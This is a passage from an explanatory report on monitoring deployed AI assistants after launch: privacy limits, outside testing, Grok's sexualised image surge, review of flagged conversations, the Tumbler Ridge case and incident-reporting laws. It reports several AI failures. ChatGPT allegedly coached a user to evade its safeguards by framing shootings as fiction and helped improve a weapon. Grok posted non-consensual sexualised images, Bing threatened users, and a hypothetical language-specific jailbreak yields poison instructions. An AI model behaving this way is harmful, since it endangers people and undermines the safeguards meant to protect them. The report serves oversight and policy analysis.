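The missing conversations may also be more dangerous. Suppose staff cannot read 20% of the conversations in the running example, and one in 10,000 of these contains an unlisted harm, compared with one in 100,000 of the rest. Even if staff found every case in the conversations they could read, they would count 800 a day and estimate a total of 1,000, when the real total would be 2,800.

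In these cases the company could read more if it changed its settings or contracts, but Apple has built its system to prevent this. heise online's *New chatbot Siri*, written before the launch, explained that Apple does not see what users write when their requests go to its Private Cloud Compute servers. Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) reported that the same approach now extends to partners' data centres, including Google's. Apple says outside experts can check its promise. The conversation history syncs between the user's own devices, as The Next Web reported, so the user may still have a harmful reply that the company has never seen.

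### How Apple learns of a harmful reply

Apple asks users to report bad Siri AI replies through a button called Report a Concern, which it describes as the best way to give feedback. Users may need to tap and hold the reply to see the button, which works only while the reply is on the screen. They choose a category and can add a description or attachments. Apple also receives the device model, the language, and the versions of the operating system and the AI model, which would help staff see whether a problem began with an update. Apple's support staff have no access to the prompt, the reply or the report.

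According to Apple's *Report a Concern & Privacy*, most reports carry a random identifier that Apple does not link to the user's account, though reports about certain beta features are an exception. The unlinked identifier protects people who report something embarrassing, but it probably also prevents Apple from asking them questions or warning them unless they include contact details.

The button will miss many of the harms that matter most. Someone who follows bad medical advice may not fall ill until long after reading the reply, and the target of a scam never sees the reply at all. Reports of serious harm may also be hard to find among the rest. If users in the running example report one in 100 of the 500 dangerous replies a day, and complain that one in 10,000 of the others is slow, wrong or annoying, Apple's staff would have to find five reports among 50,000.

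### What the privacy costs

Keeping no conversations benefits users because people tell assistants about illnesses, debts and affairs, and a company can't leak a conversation it didn't keep or hand it to a court. A search like OpenAI's also requires software to read the conversations in which people are most upset. Grouping conversations doesn't entirely remove the privacy risk. *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, and *CanaryBench* (2026) is a stress test for leaks in them.

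A lack of logs does the most damage when a harm is one that nobody listed, because the company will not have been counting it. When the first report of a new harm arrives, a company with logs can search them to learn whether the assistant gave similar answers to five people or to 50,000. Without logs, staff cannot find the people who already received the answer. They can only ask the model the same question many times and count new cases from then on.

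Staff can learn some things without reading anyone's messages. *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) proposes watching for sudden jumps in output and for the same structure appearing in many unrelated contexts, without storing raw content or identifying users. The paper offers a framework but no test results. Staff could see from a jump that something had changed, but they would usually have to read some examples to learn what.

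A panel of volunteers would restore more of the lost information. If 1% of users in the running example agreed to share their conversations, staff could search 5 million replies a day, as many as the assistant produces in a 1% launch stage. But the volunteers would differ from other users, and few people would share a conversation they were ashamed of. A company that keeps no logs can reasonably defend that choice if it pays for a panel and for extensive testing by outsiders. If it relies only on a report button, it has little basis for saying its assistant causes few unexpected harms.

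### Tests by outsiders

Outside testers know what they typed, so they can notice when an expected response, such as an alert to a parent about a child, never comes. A parent wouldn't know to complain about a missing alert, and the company may not notice it either.

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, found this kind of failure. OpenAI had announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, with extra protections including notifying parents about dangerous conversations. Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts that summer, and after the launch it repeated the same prompts, more than 4,000 in total, on the same kinds of account. The teen version refused explicit sexual role-play, but it failed to refer users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. Some protections had got worse. Accounts registered to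 adults never switched to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

The testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. If alerts worked on at least 21% of new accounts, the chance of getting none from 13 accounts would be 5% or less. The sample is therefore large enough to show that alerts on new accounts were unreliable, if OpenAI's system treated the testers as it would real teenagers.

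OpenAI disputes that, saying the testing did not reflect how the safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). A new account that immediately raises one alarming subject after another may look unlike a real child's, but a real child in crisis may also have a new account, especially in the first weeks of a mass launch. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing how often it alerted parents when its reviewers judged a conversation on a new account to be dangerous. Common Sense Media's institute for this work takes money from companies whose products it evaluates, but says it alone controls its research and what it publishes.

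### Grok's image edits on X

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X offered users a feature for altering real photos. People could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

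Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from an analytics company to count more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They had AI models examine 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images from a slightly longer period. The group classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which gives about 3 million overall.

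The estimates differ partly because the second includes men and children and counts anyone in underwear or swimwear. Neither classification tested whether the person was real or had objected. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total, with a sampling error range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

X could have found this with simple checks. The volume of images had risen 14-fold, and a random sample of 100 would have included about 40 sexualised pictures of women. By the rule of three, a random sample of 600 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one sexualised picture of a child.

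It isn't publicly known when X's staff first noticed the problem. X's safety account warned people at the start of January against using Grok to make illegal content, so the company knew of the danger within days (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). The women in the pictures were objecting publicly, and outside researchers found that Grok was producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour (Nolan, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, 2026). On 6 January X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the network's history and didn't mention the images.

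| Date in January 2026 | Restriction | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 | Only paying users could make images with Grok on X | Pay, or use the separate Grok app |
| 14 | Grok's X account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users; X also blocked some images by location | Ask for leotards or one-piece swimsuits on X, or make sexual images privately in the app or on Grok's website |

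Conger and colleagues date the first restriction to 8 January, while The Independent gives 9 January. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate app still made pictures for people without a subscription. DW reported the second set of restrictions, and a day later The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that the block was not yet working. The restrictions also did not affect images already posted. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

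Regulators in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States quickly began investigations. Ofcom, the British media regulator, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. *Global pressure forces X to restrict Grok over sexualised deepfake images* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that California's attorney general also opened an investigation and that some countries blocked Grok. X announced its second set of restrictions the same day as the California investigation. A final ruling takes much longer, and Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October.

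Tools for undressing people in photos had existed for years, so any list of harms should have included this one. The case is more useful as evidence of how much outsiders can do when they can see a product's output. Journalists and campaigners could count Grok's images because it posted them publicly. They could not count what people made in the Grok app in the same way, nor could they do so for a private assistant on a phone.

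In an earlier case, the behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot surprised the company. Within days of its launch in February 2023, users and journalists published long conversations in which the chatbot threatened people or declared its love for them. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and limited conversations to five turns.

### What an intake for outside reports needs

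The reporting system must accept reports from people who don't use the product, since a woman whose photo was altered or the target of a scam may not have an account. It should work in every language the product launches in and accept screenshots, because staff may be unable to look up the conversation. All reports should go to one queue, because if three departments each get one report of the same failure, all three may dismiss it as an oddity. That queue should include support tickets, press enquiries and emails to executives, which is how OpenAI received its first warnings about GPT-4o.

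If users send 50,000 reports a day and each takes a minute to read, reading them all would take more than 100 full-time staff. Software can group duplicates, but it should rank the groups by possible harm first, and only then by how many reports each contains. One credible report of a poisoning should reach a person within the hour, even if no other report matches it.

Staff then need to reproduce the failure with the same model version and language and, if the user agrees, the same stored memories. If a question gets a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, someone who tries it ten times has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Failing to reproduce a serious problem in a few tries is therefore a poor reason to close the report.

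Once staff confirm a failure, they should search the conversations they can read for similar cases, add the failure to the company's tests and classifiers, and check whether the law requires a report (a later section covers those duties). If the case is serious, they should tell the person with authority to switch off the feature the same day. During the nine-day surge on X, each day of delay meant about 200,000 more sexualised images of women.

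Researchers need a technical contact who can tell them whether their test accounts have the right settings. Such a contact might have narrowed the dispute over ChatGPT for Teens. They also need written permission to test, so that the company doesn't ban or sue them. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over how it had collected data from X for a study of hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026.

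A company can test its intake of harm reports by submitting invented ones. Each month, people the intake staff don't know could send 20 of these reports through different routes and in different languages, with some describing a serious injury. The company would then record how many reached someone with the authority to act and how long each took.

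## Reviewing flagged conversations and deciding whom to warn

When a flag or an outside report suggests that a user is dangerous or in danger, someone has to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. Reviewers usually have only the text and a few minutes to read it.

### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, sets out how the company handles signs of violence in ChatGPT:

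1. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and software that recognises known files flag a conversation or account.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules or pass the case on.
3. If the breach justifies a ban, OpenAI disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal.
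4. A small share of cases, those with signs of serious real-world harm, get a deeper investigation. Staff rate the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
5. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

OpenAI decides separately whether to ban a user and whether to report them to the police. It discloses most bans only to the user, so someone can lose an account for planning violence without anyone else being told. Users notice bans and can appeal them, but someone wrongly reported to the police may not find out until an officer arrives.

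### Why most flags never reach a person

In the running example, the self-harm cascade leaves about 302,000 flags a day. If one person can review 200 a day, which allows 2.4 minutes for each in an eight-hour shift, the company needs

302,000 / 200 = 1,510 reviewers

on duty every day. With five-day working weeks that means employing about 2,100 people, before holidays and sickness, and they would cover only one kind of harm. Grouping the flags by conversation would help. If an affected conversation contains two or three worrying messages, the flags come from roughly 200,000 conversations, which 1,000 reviewers could read.

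A company that won't hire that many people has to handle most flags automatically, for instance by showing a helpline banner. OpenAI is letting its software do more without a reviewer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises an October announcement that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. OpenAI did not define the warning signs.

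The remaining flags need ranking. Suppose that 100 reviewers are on duty and can read 20,000 flags, about 7% of the total. The usual approach is to multiply the severity of the possible harm by its likelihood and review the highest scores first. For example, one flag might carry a 1% chance of a death and another a 50% chance of a serious injury. If the company treats a death as 100 times as bad as a serious injury, the first flag scores 1 and the second 0.5. If it treats a death as 20 times as bad, the first scores only 0.2 and ranks below the second. A named person should choose that number, rather than whoever wrote the software.

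Ranking works worst for people who are vague. The likelihood score comes from models that are best at detecting blunt statements, so a teenager who only hints at a plan may rank below an adult who writes openly about suicidal thoughts but is in no immediate danger. Staff don't read the flags below the cut-off, so they don't learn which of them the ranking got wrong. A company can set aside 1,000 of the 20,000 daily reviews for flags picked at random from below the cut-off. If one in 1,000 flags below the cut-off is urgent, about 280 urgent cases a day go unread. The sample would find only about one urgent case a day, but after a month staff would have about 30 examples of what the ranking misses.

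### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In the best-known dispute over a decision of this kind, the flag did reach a human reviewer. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. She also injured about 25 people, according to police allegations reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

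OpenAI's description of events comes mainly from a letter that its vice president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), sent to Canadian ministers on 26 February. An automated system detected Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but made no referral because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for doing so. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed.

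O'Leary also described looser criteria, drawn up with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider a referral. She wrote that if OpenAI discovered the June 2025 account today, these criteria would lead to a referral.

That statement is weak evidence that the new criteria work, since everyone now knows what Van Rootselaar did. A better test would be to have reviewers who don't know the outcomes apply the criteria to every account OpenAI banned for violence in June 2025, including hers. The criteria would look useful if the reviewers picked out her account and 20 others, but if they picked out 5,000 others, the police would probably have struggled to act on hers.

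O'Leary wrote that the work with experts on the criteria had begun "several months ago". If the new criteria were already in use before 10 February, reviewing accounts banned under the old ones might have led to a referral in time. A company that changes its threshold should apply the new one to old cases, starting with the most serious.

Giansante (2026), in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, writes that employees debated the flagged messages and that some urged the company to alert Canadian police. According to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, people suing OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the authorities. Their claim is compatible with O'Leary's letter, because a threat can seem credible without seeming imminent.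 But it raises the question of who could overrule the reviewers, and whether that person had to write down why.

CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two articles in the magazine Mother Jones, the later of which relied on several unnamed sources. The magazine reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical, praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer, and later suggested how to improve it. If so, a police referral was only one of the missed chances, because a monitor that read the assistant's replies could also have caught the advice.

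### Apology, lawsuits and a bill

In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026). In September Eby accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Victims' families had already filed seven lawsuits, and school staff and students filed 30 more that month (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). The province then also sued. Its attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the government (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

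By November there were 41 lawsuits, all in California. OpenAI first argued that they belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. It then asked the judge to dismiss them, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US Constitution protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. Mark Stacey, who lost his wife in the shooting, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

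On 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ruled on a narrower matter. She ordered that the chat logs, which OpenAI had wanted to keep secret, be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the US law against disclosing users' electronic communications applies to ChatGPT. People who confide in a chatbot may therefore have less legal protection than they expect.

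In June, Canada's government introduced an online safety bill, C-34, that would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence (paNOW, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). British Columbia welcomed the bill but had wanted more (Winnipeg Free Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In late September, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached Van Rootselaar, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, though it was unclear whether he meant this bill (paNOW, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

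### How low the threshold should be

Most people who write about hurting someone never do it. Some are angry, joking or writing a thriller, and others have obsessive-compulsive disorder and are horrified by violent thoughts they can't get rid of. Suppose that 100,000 of the 100 million users in the running example express violent thoughts in a year, and that ten of them later attack someone. The table uses invented figures to show what might happen at three thresholds.

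| The company reports a user who... | Future attackers reported | Other people reported | Share of reports about a future attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| names a target, a weapon and a time | 2 of 10 | 20 | 9% |
| makes a serious threat without a full plan | 5 of 10 | 500 | 1% |
| writes anything violent that sounds sincere | 8 of 10 | 10,000 | 0.08% |

Moving from the second threshold to the third reaches three more attackers and adds 9,500 reports about people who would not have attacked anyone. Better reviewers would improve every row, but because only one person in 10,000 is a future attacker, even a reviewer who wrongly reported 1% of the others would produce about 1,000 of these reports.

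Supporters of a lower threshold can accept this arithmetic. Eight people died in Tumbler Ridge, and a report can lead to something as mild as a phone call or a check for guns in the house. Many people who would never kill anyone still need help, or are frightening someone who needs it. Giansante argues that companies shouldn't set the threshold themselves. The law requires banks to report signs of money laundering and health professionals to report patients who pose a serious threat, while AI companies decide for themselves what to report.

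The comparison with health professionals is imperfect because they can question the patient in person, while a reviewer may not know whether the account's owner wrote the message. Penalising companies for missed reports but not for false ones would also encourage them to report every doubtful case. Giansante believes the present incentives favour inaction. That was probably true in June 2025, but it is less obvious for a company facing 41 lawsuits over a report it didn't make.

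Opponents of reporting users to the police argue that a false report can lead to a visit that frightens someone in distress, and that a visit by armed officers can end badly. Malicious people could also type threats into someone else's account to have the police sent to that person's home. A company that reads private conversations and passes some to the police is carrying out surveillance, even if it means well, and governments may later want reports about other subjects. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* presents the case as a conflict between public safety and privacy from companies and the state. If users stop confiding violent thoughts because they might be reported, the assistant can't try to calm them down and the company can't use those conversations to detect danger.

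OpenAI has released one figure that bears on the dispute. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February, so this is about one referral for every 4.5 million users. At that rate, the running example would have about 22 referrals a quarter, or some 90 a year, which falls between the first two rows of the table. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it gave no figures for arrests, false reports or earlier quarters.

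It did link to two news stories. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, but the outcome so far doesn't prove it. A company should send both sides of the conversation, because a threat can look different if the assistant suggested it or the user had asked for a story.

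OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Outsiders could judge the threshold much better if the report said how many cases reached the deeper investigation, how many OpenAI referred to the police, and what the police found. The police would have to supply their findings, and a company could ask for them with each referral.

A middle course is to have someone outside the company review a case before the police do. Giansante mentions reported talks between Altman and Canada's AI minister about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. A panel of these experts could include people trained in threat assessment who know the local services. But it would have to work at night, and it would expose private conversations to more readers.

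### Violence, self-harm and children

OpenAI has different rules for danger to others, danger to oneself and danger to a child.

| Situation | Whom OpenAI may tell | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| User may attack someone | Police | Imminent and credible risk, after investigation |
| Adult may harm themselves | An adult the user has chosen | User has set up a trusted contact, and trained staff have reviewed the case |
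| Teenager in acute distress | Parent | Linked accounts, and both software and reviewers see possible signs |
| Teenager loses account over violence | Parent | Linked accounts; since July 2026 |

The differences between these rules are defensible. The target of an attack doesn't know about the danger and can't ask for help. A suicidal adult has a stronger claim to decide who finds out, so OpenAI steers that person towards helplines, relatives and, in the most serious cases, emergency services. Parents are responsible for their children, so OpenAI may alert them without asking the teenager each time. When someone threatens both themselves and others, as an attacker who plans to die does, reviewers should apply the rule for violence.

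OpenAI has since introduced the trusted-contact feature, which was still a plan in April. It covers only users who named a contact in advance, and the most isolated users may have nobody to name. In the running example, 150,000 users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If 5% of them had named a contact, the other 142,500 would get only the banner and the assistant's replies.

Parental alerts reach parents by email, text message or app notification. They contain only what a parent needs to support the child, and parents cannot read the conversations. OpenAI is also working on alerts for when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence. Parents are alerted only if the teenager uses the linked account, the classifier flags the conversation and a reviewer agrees. In Common Sense Media's tests on new accounts, no parent got an alert, which shows that having the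 feature does not ensure that parents are warned. Alerts could not have helped when OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar in June 2025, because it did not introduce parental controls until that autumn. Corley's ruling describes her as a user who had identified herself as a minor.

A parent can also be the cause of the danger. If a child writes about a violent father, an automatic alert to him could put the child in more danger. Reviewers need to be able to alert another adult or a child-protection service instead, and software should never send such an alert without a reviewer's approval.

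Other assistants leave more to the user. Anthropic's crisis feature for Claude offers a helpline and a safety plan within the conversation. Unlike OpenAI's feature, it doesn't require the user to have chosen a contact beforehand. A company like Apple, which says it keeps no Siri AI queries, has no stored conversation for a reviewer to read, so its assistant has to respond during the conversation. When a phone company distributes another company's model, the developer may have the alarming text while the phone company has the customer's name and address. Their contract has to specify who reviews the case and who calls the police, because otherwise each may assume the other will.

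The police also contact the companies. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026. In the previous half-year it received ten and disclosed data in response to one, according to a separate OpenAI report. These numbers are small, but a company needs someone available at any hour to check whether such a request is genuine, since a stalker could pretend to be a police officer.

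### The reviewers

Staffing is harder when reviewers must cover many languages, because even a language with few flags can need several people. In the running example, a language with 0.5% of the flags would account for about 1,500 a day, enough work for seven or eight people. A language with five flags a day needs almost as many, because keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs, or about five with holidays. A company may share reviewers for languages with few flags with other companies, or keep some on call at night. Translation software can help sort the queue, but it can misread idioms, so a fluent speaker should read the original before anyone decides to make a police report.

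Reviewers also need local knowledge. An experienced reviewer in California may not know which police force covers a village in another country, whether its officers treat a suicide attempt as a crime, or whether reporting a gay teenager's conversation could put the teenager in danger. O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police only after the shooting. A company can arrange police contacts in each country before launching there, and decide in which countries it will not report self-harm to the police.

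Reviewing flagged conversations can harm reviewers' mental health. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by US content moderators who said the job had harmed theirs. In the running example, two-thirds of the flags are correct, so someone who reviews 200 a day reads about 134 messages from people with suicidal thoughts, or roughly 30,000 in a working year. Ranking makes this worse because reviewers spend their day on the most serious cases.

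Exhausted reviewers may also make worse decisions. A threat that would have alarmed them in their first week may seem ordinary after a hundred others that day, so the company's threshold rises without anyone deciding to raise it. To detect this, managers can slip old cases with known decisions into the queue and compare results between the start and end of a shift, or between new and experienced staff. Shorter shifts on the worst material, rotation to other work and confidential counselling would help, but they reduce the number of reviews per day. At 100 reviews a day instead of 200, the queue of 302,000 would need about 3,000 people on duty. A company that plans on 200 should first check that people can keep up that pace for a year.

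## Reporting incidents to regulators and the public

A company that confirms a failure may have to report it to a regulator as well as decide whom to warn. Most dangerous replies never lead to a report, because the laws mainly cover harm that has already happened and a company can report only what it knows about. In the running example, the assistant gives 500 dangerous replies a day, or 5,000 over ten days. If one in 100 led to a serious injury and the company heard of one injury in 50, there would be 50 injuries in those ten days and the company would know of one.

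An injury is reportable only if the law covers both the company and the product, the harm is a type the law lists, and the assistant contributed to it. The table compares five sets of rules.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruptions | National authority | No routine publication | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
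| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European Commission's AI Office | No routine publication | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, police or another suitable authority | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yes |
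| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Yearly from July 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention | The data in the reports | Yes, but reporting has not begun |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, police or another suitable authority | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 |

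### The European rules

The EU AI Act (2024) defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires the provider to report once it establishes a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

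Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. A general assistant is not high-risk merely because people confide in it. The EU has also delayed the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 55 matters more for an assistant. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has systemic risk. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets deadlines for these reports. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for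 serious harm to health, including mental health, or to property. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but Article 55 still applies to companies that don't sign.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

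- someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

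A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly identical definitions but a shorter deadline. The 72-hour reporting period can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer that learns this on a Friday evening must report by Monday evening, so staff need to record when they first had reason to suspect an incident. Both laws let the developer amend its report later.

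Both states also exempt these reports from public-records requests. Every frontier developer must report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for not reporting. Fines are up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. New York is still setting up enforcement. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A law in Illinois, SB 315, also starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

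### Counting crisis notices

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing harmful content about suicide and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many of these referral notices they issued and describe their protocols, but they do not have to report individual cases. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

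It is unclear whether a phone assistant counts as a companion chatbot. The definition covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. Many modern assistants fit this description. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, and stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that form no such relationship. An analysis for the California Legislature contrasted general-use models such as ChatGPT with products marketed as companions, but the final text does not exempt general assistants.

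The number of notices will be hard to interpret. If the assistant in the running example showed a notice for each of the 302,000 flags its cascade leaves every day, the yearly total would be about 110 million, a third of it from false alarms. If it found only half as many real cases, the total would be about 73 million, and the assistant might appear to have fewer users in crisis. An earlier draft, described in another analysis for the California Legislature, would have required counts of detected suicidal thoughts and of the times a chatbot raised the subject itself. The second count would have shown more about the assistant's behaviour.

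That draft also required independent audits, which the final law left out. California has since enacted SB 1119, signed in September, which requires independent child-safety audits and risk assessments of companion chatbots (Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026)).

### Three test cases

The following invented cases involve a phone company's assistant that runs on another company's frontier model. In each case, the model's developer has signed the European code, the incident affects people in the EU, California and New York, and the RAISE Act is already in force.

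- **Suicide:** A man kills himself after five months of daily conversations in which the assistant came to agree that his family would be better off without him. His sister sends screenshots to the phone company.
- **Scams:** Fraudsters use the assistant to write messages in Tagalog, and 3,000 people lose $6 million within a month.
- **Jailbreak:** A tester finds that a certain request gets instructions for making a poison in Ewe, although the model refuses it in every other language tested. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used the instructions.

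| Rule | Suicide | Scams | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | No | No | No |
| EU, Article 55 and code | Probably, within 10 days | Arguably, within 15 days | No incident report |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| SB 243, if it covers the assistant | Only in the yearly count of notices | No | No |

The suicide probably triggers the European duty because the screenshots suggest the model contributed to the death. But the duty falls on the developer, and the sister wrote to the phone company. If the phone company takes three weeks to forward her message, the developer's ten days may not start until then. The contract between the two companies should set a much shorter limit for forwarding such messages, such as 24 hours. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not cover the death, and even 51 similar suicides would not qualify as a catastrophe unless they came from a single incident.

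Losses from the scams fall far short of $1 billion, and people directed the scams, so they are not the unsupervised crimes that the two state laws describe. In Europe, the developer would have to decide whether the losses are serious harm to property and whether the model led to them, since the fraudsters might have managed with ordinary translation software. A cautious developer would send a short report anyway.

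The jailbreak triggers no incident report because nobody has been hurt, even though it is the case where a warning could prevent the most harm. If the jailbreak weakens safeguards against mass-casualty weapons, the European code may require the developer to update the risk assessment it gives the AI Office. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to publish the languages a model supports, but not safety results for each language. A developer could therefore list Ewe without disclosing the jailbreak. The developer should at least tell every company that distributes the model about the jailbreak, so that they can restrict the assistant in Ewe until the developer has fixed the problem.

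### What companies publish

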